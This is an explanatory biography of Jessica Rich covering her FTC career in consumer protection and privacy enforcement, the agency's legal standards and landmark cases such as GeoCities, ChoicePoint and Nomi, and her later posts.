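# Jessica Rich: a career in consumer protection and privacy, from FTC staff attorney to bureau director and policy fellow

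## Who is Jessica Rich, and how did she come to the FTC?

Jessica L. Rich is an American lawyer who works on consumer protection and privacy. She spent 26 years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. From 2013 to 2017 she directed its Bureau of Consumer Protection, which investigates fraud, false advertising and privacy violations. Before that she managed the agency's early privacy work. Since leaving government she has worked for a consumer organization, a business coalition, a university and a law firm.

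| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | Associate in commercial litigation, New York |
| 1991–1993 | Attorney, Division of Service Industry Practices, FTC |
| 1993–1998 | Counsel to the director, Bureau of Consumer Protection, FTC |
| 1998–2009 | Assistant director, later acting head, of the FTC's privacy program |
| 2009–2011 | Deputy director, Bureau of Consumer Protection |
| 2011–2013 | Associate director, Division of Financial Practices, FTC |
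| 2013–2017 | Director, Bureau of Consumer Protection |
| 2017–2018 | Vice president, Consumer Reports |
| 2018–2020 | Expert consultant, Washington |
| From February 2020 | Distinguished fellow, Georgetown Law |
| From September 2021 | Of counsel, Kelley Drye & Warren |

Most of these dates come from a CV that Rich wrote in 2021. The FTC's official biography confirms her senior posts and two degrees, and dates her appointment as director to June 17, 2013. The names of her New York firms, her first division at the FTC and the years of her junior posts there appear only in the CV. NYU Law's *Jessica Rich ’87 named director of the Federal Trade Commission’s Bureau* (2013) gives a conflicting date for when she took over Financial Practices, January 2012 rather than 2011. That notice appeared only 18 months after the event and gives a month, so the later date may well be right.

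The last entry in the table is also the latest that public profiles confirm. Kelley Drye (2021) announced her arrival on September 8 of that year, and an undated speaker page, BBB National Programs' *Jessica Rich*, gives her title there as "Of Counsel and Senior Policy Advisor for Consumer Protection". ("Of counsel" usually means a senior lawyer attached to a firm who is neither a partner nor an associate.)

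### The FTC and how it brings a case

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Its Bureau of Competition handles antitrust, its Bureau of Consumer Protection handles how businesses treat customers, and its Bureau of Economics advises both. The consumer bureau was the largest of the three, with about 450 staff when Rich ran it. It investigates single companies and whole industries, litigates, writes rules and educates the public, according to the FTC's *The Bureau of Consumer Protection*. Its lawyers work in specialized divisions, which on the FTC's 2008 staff chart include marketing practices, financial practices, enforcement, and privacy and identity protection. Rich was then one of three assistant directors in the privacy division.

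The bureau's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The wording is deliberately broad. In her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Jessica Rich*, Rich (2017) cited the Senate committee that considered the original bill in 1914 and decided against listing forbidden practices. The committee had heard that if Congress outlawed twenty practices, businesses would invent others.

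The FTC cannot pursue nonprofits or "common carriers," which include telephone companies. Its power to write rules is narrow, and it can seek financial penalties only in specific situations.

Staff attorneys begin a case by picking up leads from consumer complaints, other enforcement agencies, business and consumer groups, and the press. They investigate, and some investigations end there. If the staff want to go further, they write a recommendation, which economists and the bureau's managers review. In its annual report for fiscal 1991, the year Rich arrived, the FTC described economists working with the lawyers on proposed investigations, settlements and complaints, and giving their own advice directly to the commissioners.

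The company can usually make its case before the commission decides. In Rich's account, the staff offer many companies the chance to negotiate a settlement before recommending any action. A company that declines can meet the bureau director and then each of the commissioners, who decide by majority vote whether to issue a complaint. The president appoints the commissioners and the Senate confirms them.

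If the vote goes against the company, the FTC may file an administrative complaint or sue in federal district court. An administrative law judge inside the agency hears an administrative complaint first. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can go on to a federal appeals court. In federal district court, a judge can quickly order a business to stop and freeze its assets.

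Rich gave this account while defending the agency. Congress was considering proposals to restrict its investigations, and she opposed several of them. She also said only that "many" companies get to negotiate first, which leaves room for exceptions. Suspected fraudsters are the most likely exception, since a warning would give them time to move the money.

She also told the senators that the great majority of commission votes had been unanimous. She cited a tally by Joshua Wright, a commissioner who served in the minority. By his count, he had dissented in about 4% of votes and had written a dissent in only half a percent of consumer protection matters. One member's count is weak evidence for a claim about many years of votes, though one would expect dissents to come from minority members.

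In those years a president could not fire a commissioner at will, because of a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, Humphrey's Executor. The Court overturned that precedent in June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter, a case brought by two commissioners whom President Trump had dismissed, according to Masnick and Bode's *alvaro bedoya*, on the technology news site Techdirt.

Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding obligations without a trial. Companies commonly sign without admitting that they broke the law. The commissioners accept the agreement provisionally and publish it for comment, then vote on whether to make it final. In 1991, for example, the FTC's first two settlements over environmental advertising barred the companies from making deceptive claims that their products were safe for the ozone layer.

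A consent order matters most after a company signs it, because the FTC can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The agency can rarely fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In fiscal 1991, a builder agreed to pay $595,000 to settle charges that it had broken an order.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 covers two kinds of wrong, and the FTC must prove different things for each.

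For deception there are three elements, which the FTC set out in a policy statement of 1983:

- The company makes a statement, omits something or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
- The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

A coin-selling case from 1989 fits all three. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Seizes L.A. 'Boiler Room' Selling Coins* reported that the FTC accused a telephone sales firm of misrepresenting the value of rare coins that it sold at three times their appraised price. An ordinary buyer on the telephone has little means of checking a dealer's claim about value, and that claim is highly material to someone buying coins as an investment.

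The FTC does not have to show that any particular customer believed a false claim and lost money. In *Interview with Jessica Rich, Former Director, FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection* (Kestenbaum, 2017), Rich defended this rule, arguing that a materially false claim does damage simply by being in the market. It takes away consumers' ability to choose and puts honest competitors at a disadvantage.

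Unfairness requires no false statement, but injury is part of the test. Congress wrote the present version into the FTC Act in 1994, and it too has three elements:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Rich gave Kestenbaum the example of spying on people through computers they had rented. The spying injures customers by exposing their private lives at home. They cannot avoid software they do not know is there, and it is hard to think of a benefit to them or to competition that would outweigh the injury.

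Lawyers disagree most about the words "likely to". Kestenbaum pressed Rich on how much risk is enough when nobody has yet suffered a loss, as often happens after a data breach. Rich answered that harm has to include risk, because the FTC's job is to prevent unfair practices, not just respond to them afterward. She would not name a threshold and said it depends on the facts of each case.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has argued for a stricter reading. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson's 2024 dissent from a settlement over a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the possibility of other people misusing a product with many uses was not such proof. The text of the statute supports Rich's view that risk can count, but it doesn't specify how much risk is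 enough, so the answer has changed with the commission's majority.

### From New York to a list of federal jobs

Rich grew up in Washington. She earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1983 and a law degree from New York University in 1987, both cum laude according to her CV. At NYU she taught legal writing and edited the casebook for moot court, in which law students argue mock appeals. She then worked for four years as a commercial litigation associate at two New York firms, Friedman Wang & Bleiberg and Breed Abbott & Morgan.

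Rich told Kestenbaum that she had wanted to move back to Washington and work in government, and that she came across the FTC in a list of federal jobs. She had never heard of it, so she asked around, heard good things and applied.

The subject appealed to her at once, which she attributed partly to her upbringing. Her father was a national reporter for the *Washington Post*, whom she described as an old-style, "just-the-facts" journalist. Her mother ran a nonprofit, and the whole family read *Consumer Reports*, the product-testing magazine whose publisher hired her in 2017. She gave this account at the end of a long FTC career, so it may make her decision seem neater than it was.

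### Investment fraud, 1991 to 1993

Her first post was in the Division of Service Industry Practices, where, according to the CV, she investigated and litigated investment fraud cases. The schemes typically involved investments whose value customers could not easily judge, such as rare coins, precious metals, art or a share in a mining project.

The FTC sued the sellers and also pursued the people who made their schemes possible, including suppliers of counterfeit art and appraisers who put misleading values on investment goods.

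The sums were large for a small program. In fiscal 1991 the FTC brought seven new investment fraud cases. Three of its complaints concerned operations with combined sales of about $20 million and some 11,300 customers, and judges froze $4 million to $5 million in assets. The following year the FTC filed nine more cases, including some against sellers of gemstones, collectible stamps and entries in lotteries for wireless cable franchises. It estimated that those nine cases involved over $55 million in sales and ten thousand victims. Investment fraud cases returned about $59 million to victims that year, much of it presumably from suits filed before Rich arrived.

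These totals cover the whole program, and the FTC's annual reports don't link any of the cases to Rich. She has said only that she brought fraud cases "for a couple of years".

*Federal Trade Commission v. Sharp* (Pro, 1991) is an example of a court win for the FTC from Rich's first year there. The federal court in Nevada granted the agency a permanent injunction and partial summary judgment, which decides some of the issues without a trial. The defendants were ten people and five firms, including White Rock Mining.

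Even after an injunction stopped one seller, others sometimes targeted the people it had already cheated, a practice known as reloading. In a case filed in October 1994, the FTC alleged that two men telephoned people who had bought gemstones as investments, many at inflated prices from earlier schemes, and offered to sell the stones for a fee (FTC, 1995). The men said they had buyers waiting, but according to the FTC there were none, and some customers ended up buying more overpriced gems. One defendant agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges.

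### Counsel to the bureau director, 1993 to 1998

In 1993 Rich moved from bringing cases to a job as counsel to the bureau director. According to her CV, she reviewed the staff's recommendations before the director acted on them, coordinated the bureau's work with other FTC offices and ran larger projects, including the bureau's first strategic plan. The CV also lists a Bureau Director's Award for 1997. In this job she saw proposals from every division, which would have shown her how cases fail as well as how they succeed.

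Accounts differ on whom she worked for. Kelley Drye's *Jessica Rich Named Director of the FTC’s Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2013) names Barry Cutler, while a 2017 profile from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, names Jodie Bernstein. Both can be right. The list of former officials in the FTC's *Speeches/Articles by* shows that Bernstein became director in April 1995, when Rich had already been in the job for two years, so Rich may have worked for Cutler first.

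Bernstein had started at the FTC as a staff attorney in 1970, soon after the agency set up the bureau, and had risen to acting director before leaving in the mid-1970s. In her second spell she became known as lead counsel in the FTC's suit over Joe Camel, the cartoon camel in R.J. Reynolds' cigarette advertising. Reynolds retired the character in the summer of 1997, after a wider settlement between tobacco companies and the lawyers suing them. Government Executive's *The Sheriff at the FTC* (1998) profiled her the following January, when she was 71 and the agency was committing significant resources to policing the internet.

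That new work drew Rich out of the director's office. She became the privacy program's main manager in 1998, while Bernstein still ran the bureau. When Rich joined the law firm Kelley Drye in 2021, it counted Bernstein among its former FTC officials.

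## How did she help build the FTC's privacy program?

When the internet reached consumers in the mid-1990s, very few US laws dealt with privacy. The FTC already enforced one of them, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits who may obtain a person's credit history. But no law governed what an online shop could do with its customers' names, addresses and purchases. As Rich recalled in testimony to a House subcommittee in 2023, the agency therefore turned to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which predates the internet.

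Rich told Kestenbaum that she "made a beeline" for the new work. The staff had to apply old law to a new problem and persuade the commissioners that the law covered it. She managed the program from 1998 to 2009, then oversaw it for two more years as deputy to David Vladeck, the bureau director.

Rich says in her CV that she launched the FTC's first privacy work and crafted the legal theories behind it. The FTC's own documents support a narrower claim. The agency had been studying online privacy since 1995. It listed David Medine and Lee Peeler as staff contacts for its June 1998 report to Congress, and Peeler and Joel Winston for its first internet privacy case two months later. Rich appears as a contact on the agency's major privacy announcements from late 1999. These listings are only rough evidence, since a contact is someone who could answer questions about a matter, not necessarily the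 person who thought of it. Still, the program had a staff and a first case by the time she took over or very soon afterward.

The CV also lists all eleven years under the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, but FTC press releases from 2004 and 2005 place her in the Division of Financial Practices, which enforced the credit reporting law.

### Surveys, first cases and a request to Congress

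The staff began by surveying websites' privacy practices in March 1998, when 40 employees spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 sites. In a representative sample of 674 US commercial sites, the FTC found that 92% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

The FTC judged the sites against four principles, which government bodies in the United States, Canada and Europe had been developing since 1973:

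- Notice: a company tells people about its data practices before it collects anything.
- Choice: people can decide whether the company uses their data for other purposes.
- Access: people can see the data held about them and correct it.
- Security: the company takes reasonable steps to protect the data.

The first case came in August 1998. GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for over 2 million members, asked applicants for "optional" details such as income and marital status. According to the FTC, the company said it would not release these details without permission, then disclosed them to marketers. This was a familiar kind of deception, a false statement about a service. In May 1999, another site, Young Investor, settled charges that it had made false promises about information from children and teenagers, according to the FTC's *News Releases Concerning Privacy Cases*.

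The theory did not apply to sites that made no promises, and the FTC generally could not require a site to post a privacy policy. So when the agency pressed companies to adopt policies voluntarily, it was also getting them to make statements it could later enforce. Rich described those policies to Kestenbaum as building blocks that promoted accountability.

In 1998 and again in 1999, the FTC asked Congress to give industry more time to regulate itself, except on children's privacy. Early in 2000 the staff ran a second survey, covering 335 randomly chosen sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and 91 of the 100 busiest. Mary Culnan, a Georgetown professor, had surveyed sites in the year between. The share that posted any privacy statement had risen quickly:

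| Sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |

The first row probably overstates the improvement, because the 1998 sample covered commercial sites of all sizes, while the later samples covered only sites with heavy traffic. The staff also set a low bar, giving credit for a single line such as "This is a secure order form." When they read the statements closely, they found that only 20% of the random sites that collected identifying data followed all four principles even in part. About 41% met the standards for notice and choice. Only 8% of the random sample displayed a seal from one of the industry's privacy programs.

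In its May report to Congress, *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC concluded that self-regulation alone had fallen short. It asked for a law that would require consumer websites to follow all four principles and authorize an agency to write the detailed rules.

The vote was 3–2. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that the majority had reversed its support for self-regulation without good reason. *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary* accepted that some legislation was appropriate but held that clear notice alone would be enough in most cases. The survey partly supports both sides. Companies had responded to pressure, but mostly by posting statements, which can leave consumers with no choice.

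The report credits the staff of Financial Practices without naming anyone. In 2023, Rich said that she "wrote or oversaw" recommendations to Congress for stronger privacy powers, starting with this report. Congress had still not passed a federal privacy law by then.

### The COPPA Rule and the Safeguards Rule

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998, a few months after the FTC asked for it, and gave the agency a year to write a rule implementing it. The COPPA Rule took effect on April 21, 2000. It covers commercial sites and online services that are aimed at children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting personal information from children that young.

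According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999), these sites must:

- post a prominent link to a notice of their data practices;
- notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's information, with some exceptions;
- not demand more information than a child needs to give to take part in an activity;
- let parents review the information, have it deleted and stop further collection;
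- keep the information secure.

Unlike under Section 5, the FTC can seek financial penalties even for a first violation.

Congress had set most of these duties but left the FTC the hard question of how a website could verify that the person consenting was a parent. After a workshop in July 1999, the FTC adopted a sliding scale of verification methods for the first two years. A site that disclosed children's information to other companies or let children post it publicly needed a stronger method, such as a signed form, a credit card or a call to a toll-free number. A site that used the information only for its own marketing could accept an e-mail if it also took a further step, such as a confirming letter or telephone call.

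Civil liberties groups and the American Library Association argued that requiring consent before a child could enter a chat room would violate the child's free speech rights. The FTC answered that Congress had deliberately included chat rooms because strangers could reach children there. It did make a concession to general-audience sites, which would be responsible for a child's posting only if they knew the child was under 13 and failed to remove personal details before the posting went public.

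Rich says in her CV that she led development of the rule. When the FTC announced the final version, which it had approved 4–0, it listed her and Toby Milgrom Levin as staff contacts. In the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, it listed only Levin and two colleagues from the Division of Advertising Practices. Rich clearly had a senior role, but people outside her division shared the work and may have done much of the drafting.

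The Safeguards Rule also came from a statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which required the FTC and other regulators to set security standards for financial institutions. The FTC's rule took effect in May 2003 and covered firms such as loan brokers and money transfer companies. Each firm had to run a security program suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. It had to put named employees in charge, identify foreseeable risks, check that contractors could protect the data, and adjust the program as circumstances changed.

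The rule did not require any particular technology. A 40-member advisory committee had recommended much the same approach for websites in May 2000, reasoning that threats change too fast for a fixed standard, and other financial regulators had already issued their own versions. Rich and Laura Berger, the staff contacts, were adapting a model that others had helped shape. The model soon spread well beyond finance because the FTC began writing the same kind of program into settlements with other companies.

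### Gateway Learning: changing a promise afterward

Gateway Learning sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' information without their explicit consent. But according to the FTC, the company began renting that information, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children, to marketers in April 2003. In June it rewrote the policy to allow the sharing, and until July 1 it kept renting out information it had collected under the old one.

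Much of this was ordinary deception. Gateway had broken its promise not to share customers' information, and it had not told them about the new policy as it had said it would. The new legal step was that the FTC also charged Gateway with unfairness. From June, new customers could read an accurate policy and go elsewhere, but earlier customers had already handed over their information on the promise that it would not be shared. The FTC (2004) alleged that applying the new policy to them was likely to cause substantial injury, in part through unwanted direct mail. By that reasoning, a company cannot fix the problem just by posting a truthful new policy.

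The settlement, which the commissioners accepted 5–0 in July 2004, required Gateway to get customers' express consent before sharing the older information. It also barred the company from applying later material changes retroactively without consent. Gateway gave up just $4,608, the amount it had earned.

Howard Beales, then bureau director, told the press, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Rich was one of two staff contacts for the case, and she noted in Chief Marketer's *Gateway Learning Settles Privacy Charges* that it was unusual to allege both deception and unfairness. The IAPP wrote in its 2017 tribute to her that the case established breach of contract as a privacy violation, although the FTC did not charge breach of contract.

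Other companies worried about how far the consent requirement would reach. Visa asked the agency to confirm that the requirement did not apply under the financial privacy law, and the FTC (2004) replied that the Gateway order did not interpret or change that law. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but Visa's lawyers evidently thought this one might indicate what the law required.

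### BJ's Wholesale: weak security without a false promise

In the FTC's earlier data security cases, as in GeoCities, a company had promised to protect information and then did not. In June 2005, BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of about 150 membership stores, agreed to settle a complaint that its weak security was itself unfair. The complaint did not charge the company with deception. Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* told clients that the FTC had never before brought a Section 5 case solely over inadequate safeguards.

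According to the FTC, BJ's did not encrypt card details on its store computers, and left them in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default password. It kept them for up to 30 days after it stopped needing them. It also did too little to block unauthorized wireless connections or detect intruders. Thieves made counterfeit cards with the same card details and used them to buy millions of dollars of goods.

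The FTC's *BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2005) describes a remedy for a retailer that closely followed the Safeguards Rule, which implemented a duty Congress had imposed on financial firms. BJ's had to put employees in charge of a security program, assess its risks, install and test safeguards, and adjust them. An outside professional had to assess the program every two years for 20 years. Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005) reports that on the day the FTC announced the case, its chair, Deborah Platt Majoras, told a Senate committee that Section 5 could require any company holding sensitive data to have security procedures.

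Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, objected that it was unclear what BJ's had done wrong or how its practices differed from industry standards. If they did not differ, he argued, the case threatened everyone who handled credit cards. The FTC's complaint partly resolves this, since keeping the card data so long also broke the banks' security rules. But the FTC alleged that the five failures were unreasonable "taken together" and did not say which of them would have been enough alone, so other retailers had to guess.

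The injury was also debatable. Banks and credit unions were seeking about $13 million from BJ's, while the harm to its members, as the FTC described it, was mostly canceled cards, worry and lost time. No judge considered these arguments, because BJ's settled. Rich acknowledged in 2023 that virtually all the FTC's privacy and security cases had ended in settlements, leaving many of its theories untested. A federal appeals court did, however, uphold the FTC's use of its unfairness authority against lax security in the Wyndham case in 2015.

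Rich was the only staff contact on the press release, which suggests a leading role at staff level. All five commissioners voted for the settlement.

### ChoicePoint: a penalty for selling to impostors

ChoicePoint was a data broker that sold personal information, including Social Security numbers and credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. Criminals got access to this data by applying to become customers, and ChoicePoint approved them. Some lied about their credentials or gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses. The FTC said the company failed to tighten its checks even after receiving subpoenas about fraud going back to 2001. The breach exposed the records of more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 cases of identity theft.

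In the ChoicePoint case, the FTC could use the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allowed civil penalties. It charged ChoicePoint with providing credit histories to people who had no lawful purpose for them and failing to check who those people were. It added a deception charge under Section 5 because ChoicePoint had advertised a "rigorous credentialing process." In January 2006, the company agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million for consumers. BJ's, charged only under Section 5, had paid no penalty. The difference had more to do with the statutes than with how serious the two breaches were.

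BJ's settled with the FTC before ChoicePoint did, although the IAPP dates the ChoicePoint action to 2005 and BJ's to 2006. The IAPP also says the FTC based the ChoicePoint case on California's new breach notification law, but the FTC enforces federal law and brought no such charge. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, did credit a state breach disclosure law with making the settlement possible, since a secret breach is hard to investigate.

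Rich was again the only staff contact, but the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission assisted with the case. The privacy advocacy group EPIC (2006) also pointed out in a press release that the settlement followed EPIC's own complaint.

ChoicePoint's security failed again after the 2006 order. In April 2008 the company switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months. An intruder searched the database for 30 days, compromising the information of 13,750 people. The FTC took ChoicePoint back to court for violating the order, and in October 2009 the company agreed to pay another $275,000 and report on its security every two months for two years.

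### Google, Facebook and Twitter

Rich became deputy director in 2009. According to her CV, she oversaw the privacy and advertising programs, including enforcement against large technology platforms, and reviewed staff recommendations alongside Vladeck. She was less directly involved in individual cases than in her earlier job.

Twitter settled in 2010 over security failures that had let intruders take control of accounts. Google settled in 2011 over Buzz, a social network built on Gmail users' information. Facebook settled in November 2011, about the time Rich moved to Financial Practices. According to the IAPP, the FTC treated Facebook's retroactive changes to users' privacy settings as unfair, extending its reasoning in Gateway Learning about retroactive changes to a written policy.

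The Google and Facebook cases also involved Safe Harbor, a program that let US companies receive personal data from the European Union if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Rich told Kestenbaum that the FTC brought 39 Safe Harbor cases, and that she believed all of them began with its own investigations because European regulators referred very few. The shortage of referrals made it hard to find violations of the principles themselves, she said, though the FTC found them at Google, Facebook and Myspace.

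In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC could seek the penalty because Google was already under an order. By then Rich was running Financial Practices.

### The privacy review and the 2012 report

While these cases went on, the staff held public roundtables to reconsider the approach behind them. The FTC described the roundtables to Congress in July 2010 as a major effort to re-examine traditional approaches to privacy in light of new technologies and business models. According to an IAPP profile, Rich launched and led this "re-think." The staff published a preliminary report in December 2010 and received more than 450 comments on it.

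The final report, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change*, came out in March 2012. The FTC organized its advice to businesses around three ideas:

- Privacy by design: companies build privacy into a product at every stage of development, collect only limited data and do not keep it indefinitely.
- Simplified choice: companies ask people about uses they would not expect, and need not ask about those that fit the transaction, such as delivering an order or preventing fraud.
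- Transparency: companies explain what they do with data and let people see what they hold.

Rich told Kestenbaum that Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy commissioner, had invented privacy by design and that the FTC promoted it. The FTC's approach to choice was a bigger change from 2000. That year, it had wanted websites to offer people choices about secondary uses of their data generally, including the sites' own marketing. By 2012, it accepted that asking about everything would only burden people.

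The commissioners approved the report 3–1. J. Thomas Rosch dissented because it rested on unfairness rather than deception, contrary to what he said the FTC had promised Congress. He also feared that companies would mistake its "best practices" for federal requirements. The worry was reasonable, given how closely companies had read the FTC's settlements.

The commission itself issued this report, although the IAPP calls it a staff report. Rich started the review and oversaw its first stage, but she had moved to Financial Practices by the time the report came out. She told Kestenbaum in 2017 that it had been "very influential," and pointed to the many companies that said they followed it, though such statements are weak evidence of what companies do. In the same interview she said that the burden of reading disclosures and making choices had grown even heavier since the report, and that the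 subject needed fresh thinking again.

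## What did she do in financial enforcement and as bureau director?

Rich became head of the Division of Financial Practices on January 9, 2012, according to the FTC's announcement, so the 2011 date in her CV is wrong. She told Kestenbaum that she had sought the job because it looked challenging. A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), had just begun working in the division's area.

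Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis. The new agency had a bigger budget, stronger legal powers and higher salaries than the FTC, and it quickly recruited some FTC staff. The FTC kept its authority over financial companies, and the law that created the CFPB also gave the FTC more power over car advertising and car loans. Both agencies could now pursue the same conduct by many other businesses.

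Rich had a staff of about 45 and chose their work according to what the FTC and the CFPB each did best. The CFPB could write rules and send in examiners, while the FTC mainly brought lawsuits, so she cut back on areas such as loan servicing, where regular inspection is more useful than an occasional lawsuit. She put more effort into car sales and financing, debt collection, and financial technology such as mobile payments, crowdfunding and Bitcoin. The FTC's Mobile Team moved into her division when she arrived. Its concerns included "cramming," in which outside companies add charges to a customer's phone bill without permission.

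She ran the division for only 17 months, and some of the results she described to Kestenbaum may date from her time as bureau director. They include a joint federal and state campaign against hundreds of debt collection defendants.

### Running the bureau

Edith Ramirez, then the FTC's chair, promoted Rich to director in June 2013. The bureau had eight divisions in Washington and eight regional offices. Rich recalled having meetings "every second of the day" and reading case recommendations at night and on weekends.

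The IAPP credits her with directing more than 400 enforcement actions. That is about nine a month, so her role in most of them must have been to approve or reject other people's work.

Staff in every division proposed priorities, and managers then weighed the proposals together. Consumer complaints influenced the choice. When complaints about impostor scams rose sharply, for example, Rich moved staff to that work. She considered how much money customers had lost but set no minimum, because bringing a small case could warn the public about a new scheme or stop it early.

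In September 2017, seven months after she left, Rich gave a Senate subcommittee these figures for some of the largest cases:

| Company | Conduct | Amount | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Selling "clean diesel" cars with software that evaded emissions tests | Over $11 billion | Justice Department, California |
| AMG Services | Payday loans with undisclosed and inflated fees | $1.3 billion | None listed |
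| Western Union | Long-standing use of its money transfers for fraud | $586 million | Justice Department |
| Herbalife | Allegedly deceptive multi-level marketing | $200 million | None listed |
| AT&T and T-Mobile | Cramming | At least $178 million | Federal Communications Commission, state attorneys general |

The Volkswagen sum is more than ten times the Western Union, Herbalife and phone company sums combined. Most of the "billions of dollars" that the FTC said the bureau returned under Rich therefore came from one case, which the FTC shared with the Justice Department and California. But money was not always the main point. Herbalife, which sells through a network of distributors, also had to reform how it operated.

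Rich told Kestenbaum that she was proudest of extending enforcement to new technology and of taking on big companies, even when that meant going to court. Her technology cases included those against Apple, Google and Amazon over mobile payments and apps, Asus over insecure devices, and Vizio over televisions that collected viewing data.

The FTC had limited authority over phone companies because it cannot pursue common carriers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reduced that authority further when it reclassified broadband as a common carrier service to support its net neutrality rules. Then a federal appeals court ruled against the FTC in a suit over AT&T's "unlimited data" plans. Rich said in March 2017 that the FTC had no jurisdiction over carriers at all, which she called "a bad problem that needs to be fixed." She denied that the two agencies had fought over jurisdiction and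 said the FCC had not set out to take power from the FTC. The appeals court reversed its AT&T ruling in 2018.

### The technology office, PrivacyCon and Privacy Shield

Many of these cases required people who could work out what an app or device was doing. In 2015 Rich announced the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which would do original research and help lawyers investigate. The FTC planned a two-year fellowship, a research coordinator and internships for it. In her CV, Rich calls it the FTC's first tech office, but it replaced the bureau's Mobile Technology Unit, whose chief, Kristin Cohen, took over the new office. Rich broadened the work to subjects such as connected cars, smart homes and how algorithms work.

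She also launched PrivacyCon, a public event for research on privacy and new technology, and a campaign called Every Community to reach African American, Latino and other underserved consumers.

The main international task was to replace Safe Harbor, the data transfer program whose promises the FTC had enforced against Google and Facebook. Europe's highest court struck it down in 2015. Rich says in her CV that she "oversaw" negotiations with European regulators on its successor, Privacy Shield, while Kestenbaum describes her only as "involved." The new program included commitments to closer contact with European privacy authorities and a better system for referring complaints. Rich expected this to help the FTC find substantive violations, which had been difficult under Safe Harbor. The same court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020.

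### Nomi and the argument over harm

The sharpest disagreement during Rich's directorship was about how much harm the FTC needed to show before it acted. It became public in 2015 in a case involving a small company, Nomi Technologies.

Nomi helped stores study how customers moved around. Every phone with Wi-Fi broadcasts an identifying number, and Nomi recorded a scrambled version of it. For almost a year, its privacy policy promised that people could opt out on its website or at any store that used the service. The website option worked, but no store offered a way to opt out, and apparently none told shoppers about the tracking. The FTC voted 3–2 to charge Nomi with deception.

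Ohlhausen (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, argued that the FTC should not have taken action against Nomi. She wrote that Nomi had no legal duty to offer any opt-out and that there was no evidence its mistake had hurt anyone. She feared that other companies would respond by doing "only the bare minimum on privacy."

Joshua Wright, the other dissenter, doubted that the promise was material. Of the people who viewed the policy, 3.8% opted out online, compared with less than 1% for a common way of opting out of targeted advertising. He took this to mean that people who cared had opted out on the website.

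Ramirez, Brill and McSweeny (2015), in *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny*, answered that the figure did not show what the other 96.2% intended. Some might have planned to opt out at a store, or to avoid stores that tracked them. If they saw no sign, they would reasonably have concluded that the store did not use Nomi. The majority considered the false promise itself to be the injury.

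The majority had the stronger legal argument, because deception has never required proof of a loss. But Ohlhausen mainly objected to the choice of case, and her worry about incentives was fair. A company that tracked shoppers and promised nothing would have been safer from a deception charge than Nomi was. The settlement did not change that, because it barred Nomi from misrepresenting people's choices but did not require it to offer an opt-out in stores. The FTC (2015) made the order final that September by a 3–1 vote.

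In January 2017 President Trump made Ohlhausen acting chair. In *Opening Keynote*, Ohlhausen (2017) told a conference of consumer protection lawyers on February 2 that the FTC should concentrate on "objective, concrete harms" such as lost money and risks to health and safety, and avoid "speculative injury" and "subjective types of harm." She again criticized the Nomi case, along with a $20 million settlement with Uber, which she said was about ten times the best estimate of consumers' losses.

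Four days later, Ohlhausen agreed with the FTC's charge that Vizio had deceived customers by not telling them about its data collection, but she questioned the charge that sharing their viewing habits without consent was unfair. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, wrote that there might be good policy reasons to treat viewing data as sensitive, but that the statute required substantial injury. She promised to study what that requirement meant for personal information.

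Rich based her reply, in the Kestenbaum interview that March, on her view that harm includes risk. She said companies were making a lot of money from personal data and should protect it "even when it may impose some burdens on them." When a complaint was about how a company used data rather than about theft, she would consider how sensitive the data was, what risks the practice created and what kind of harm could follow. She cited a case about nude photos posted online as a privacy injury that the FTC had already treated as unfair.

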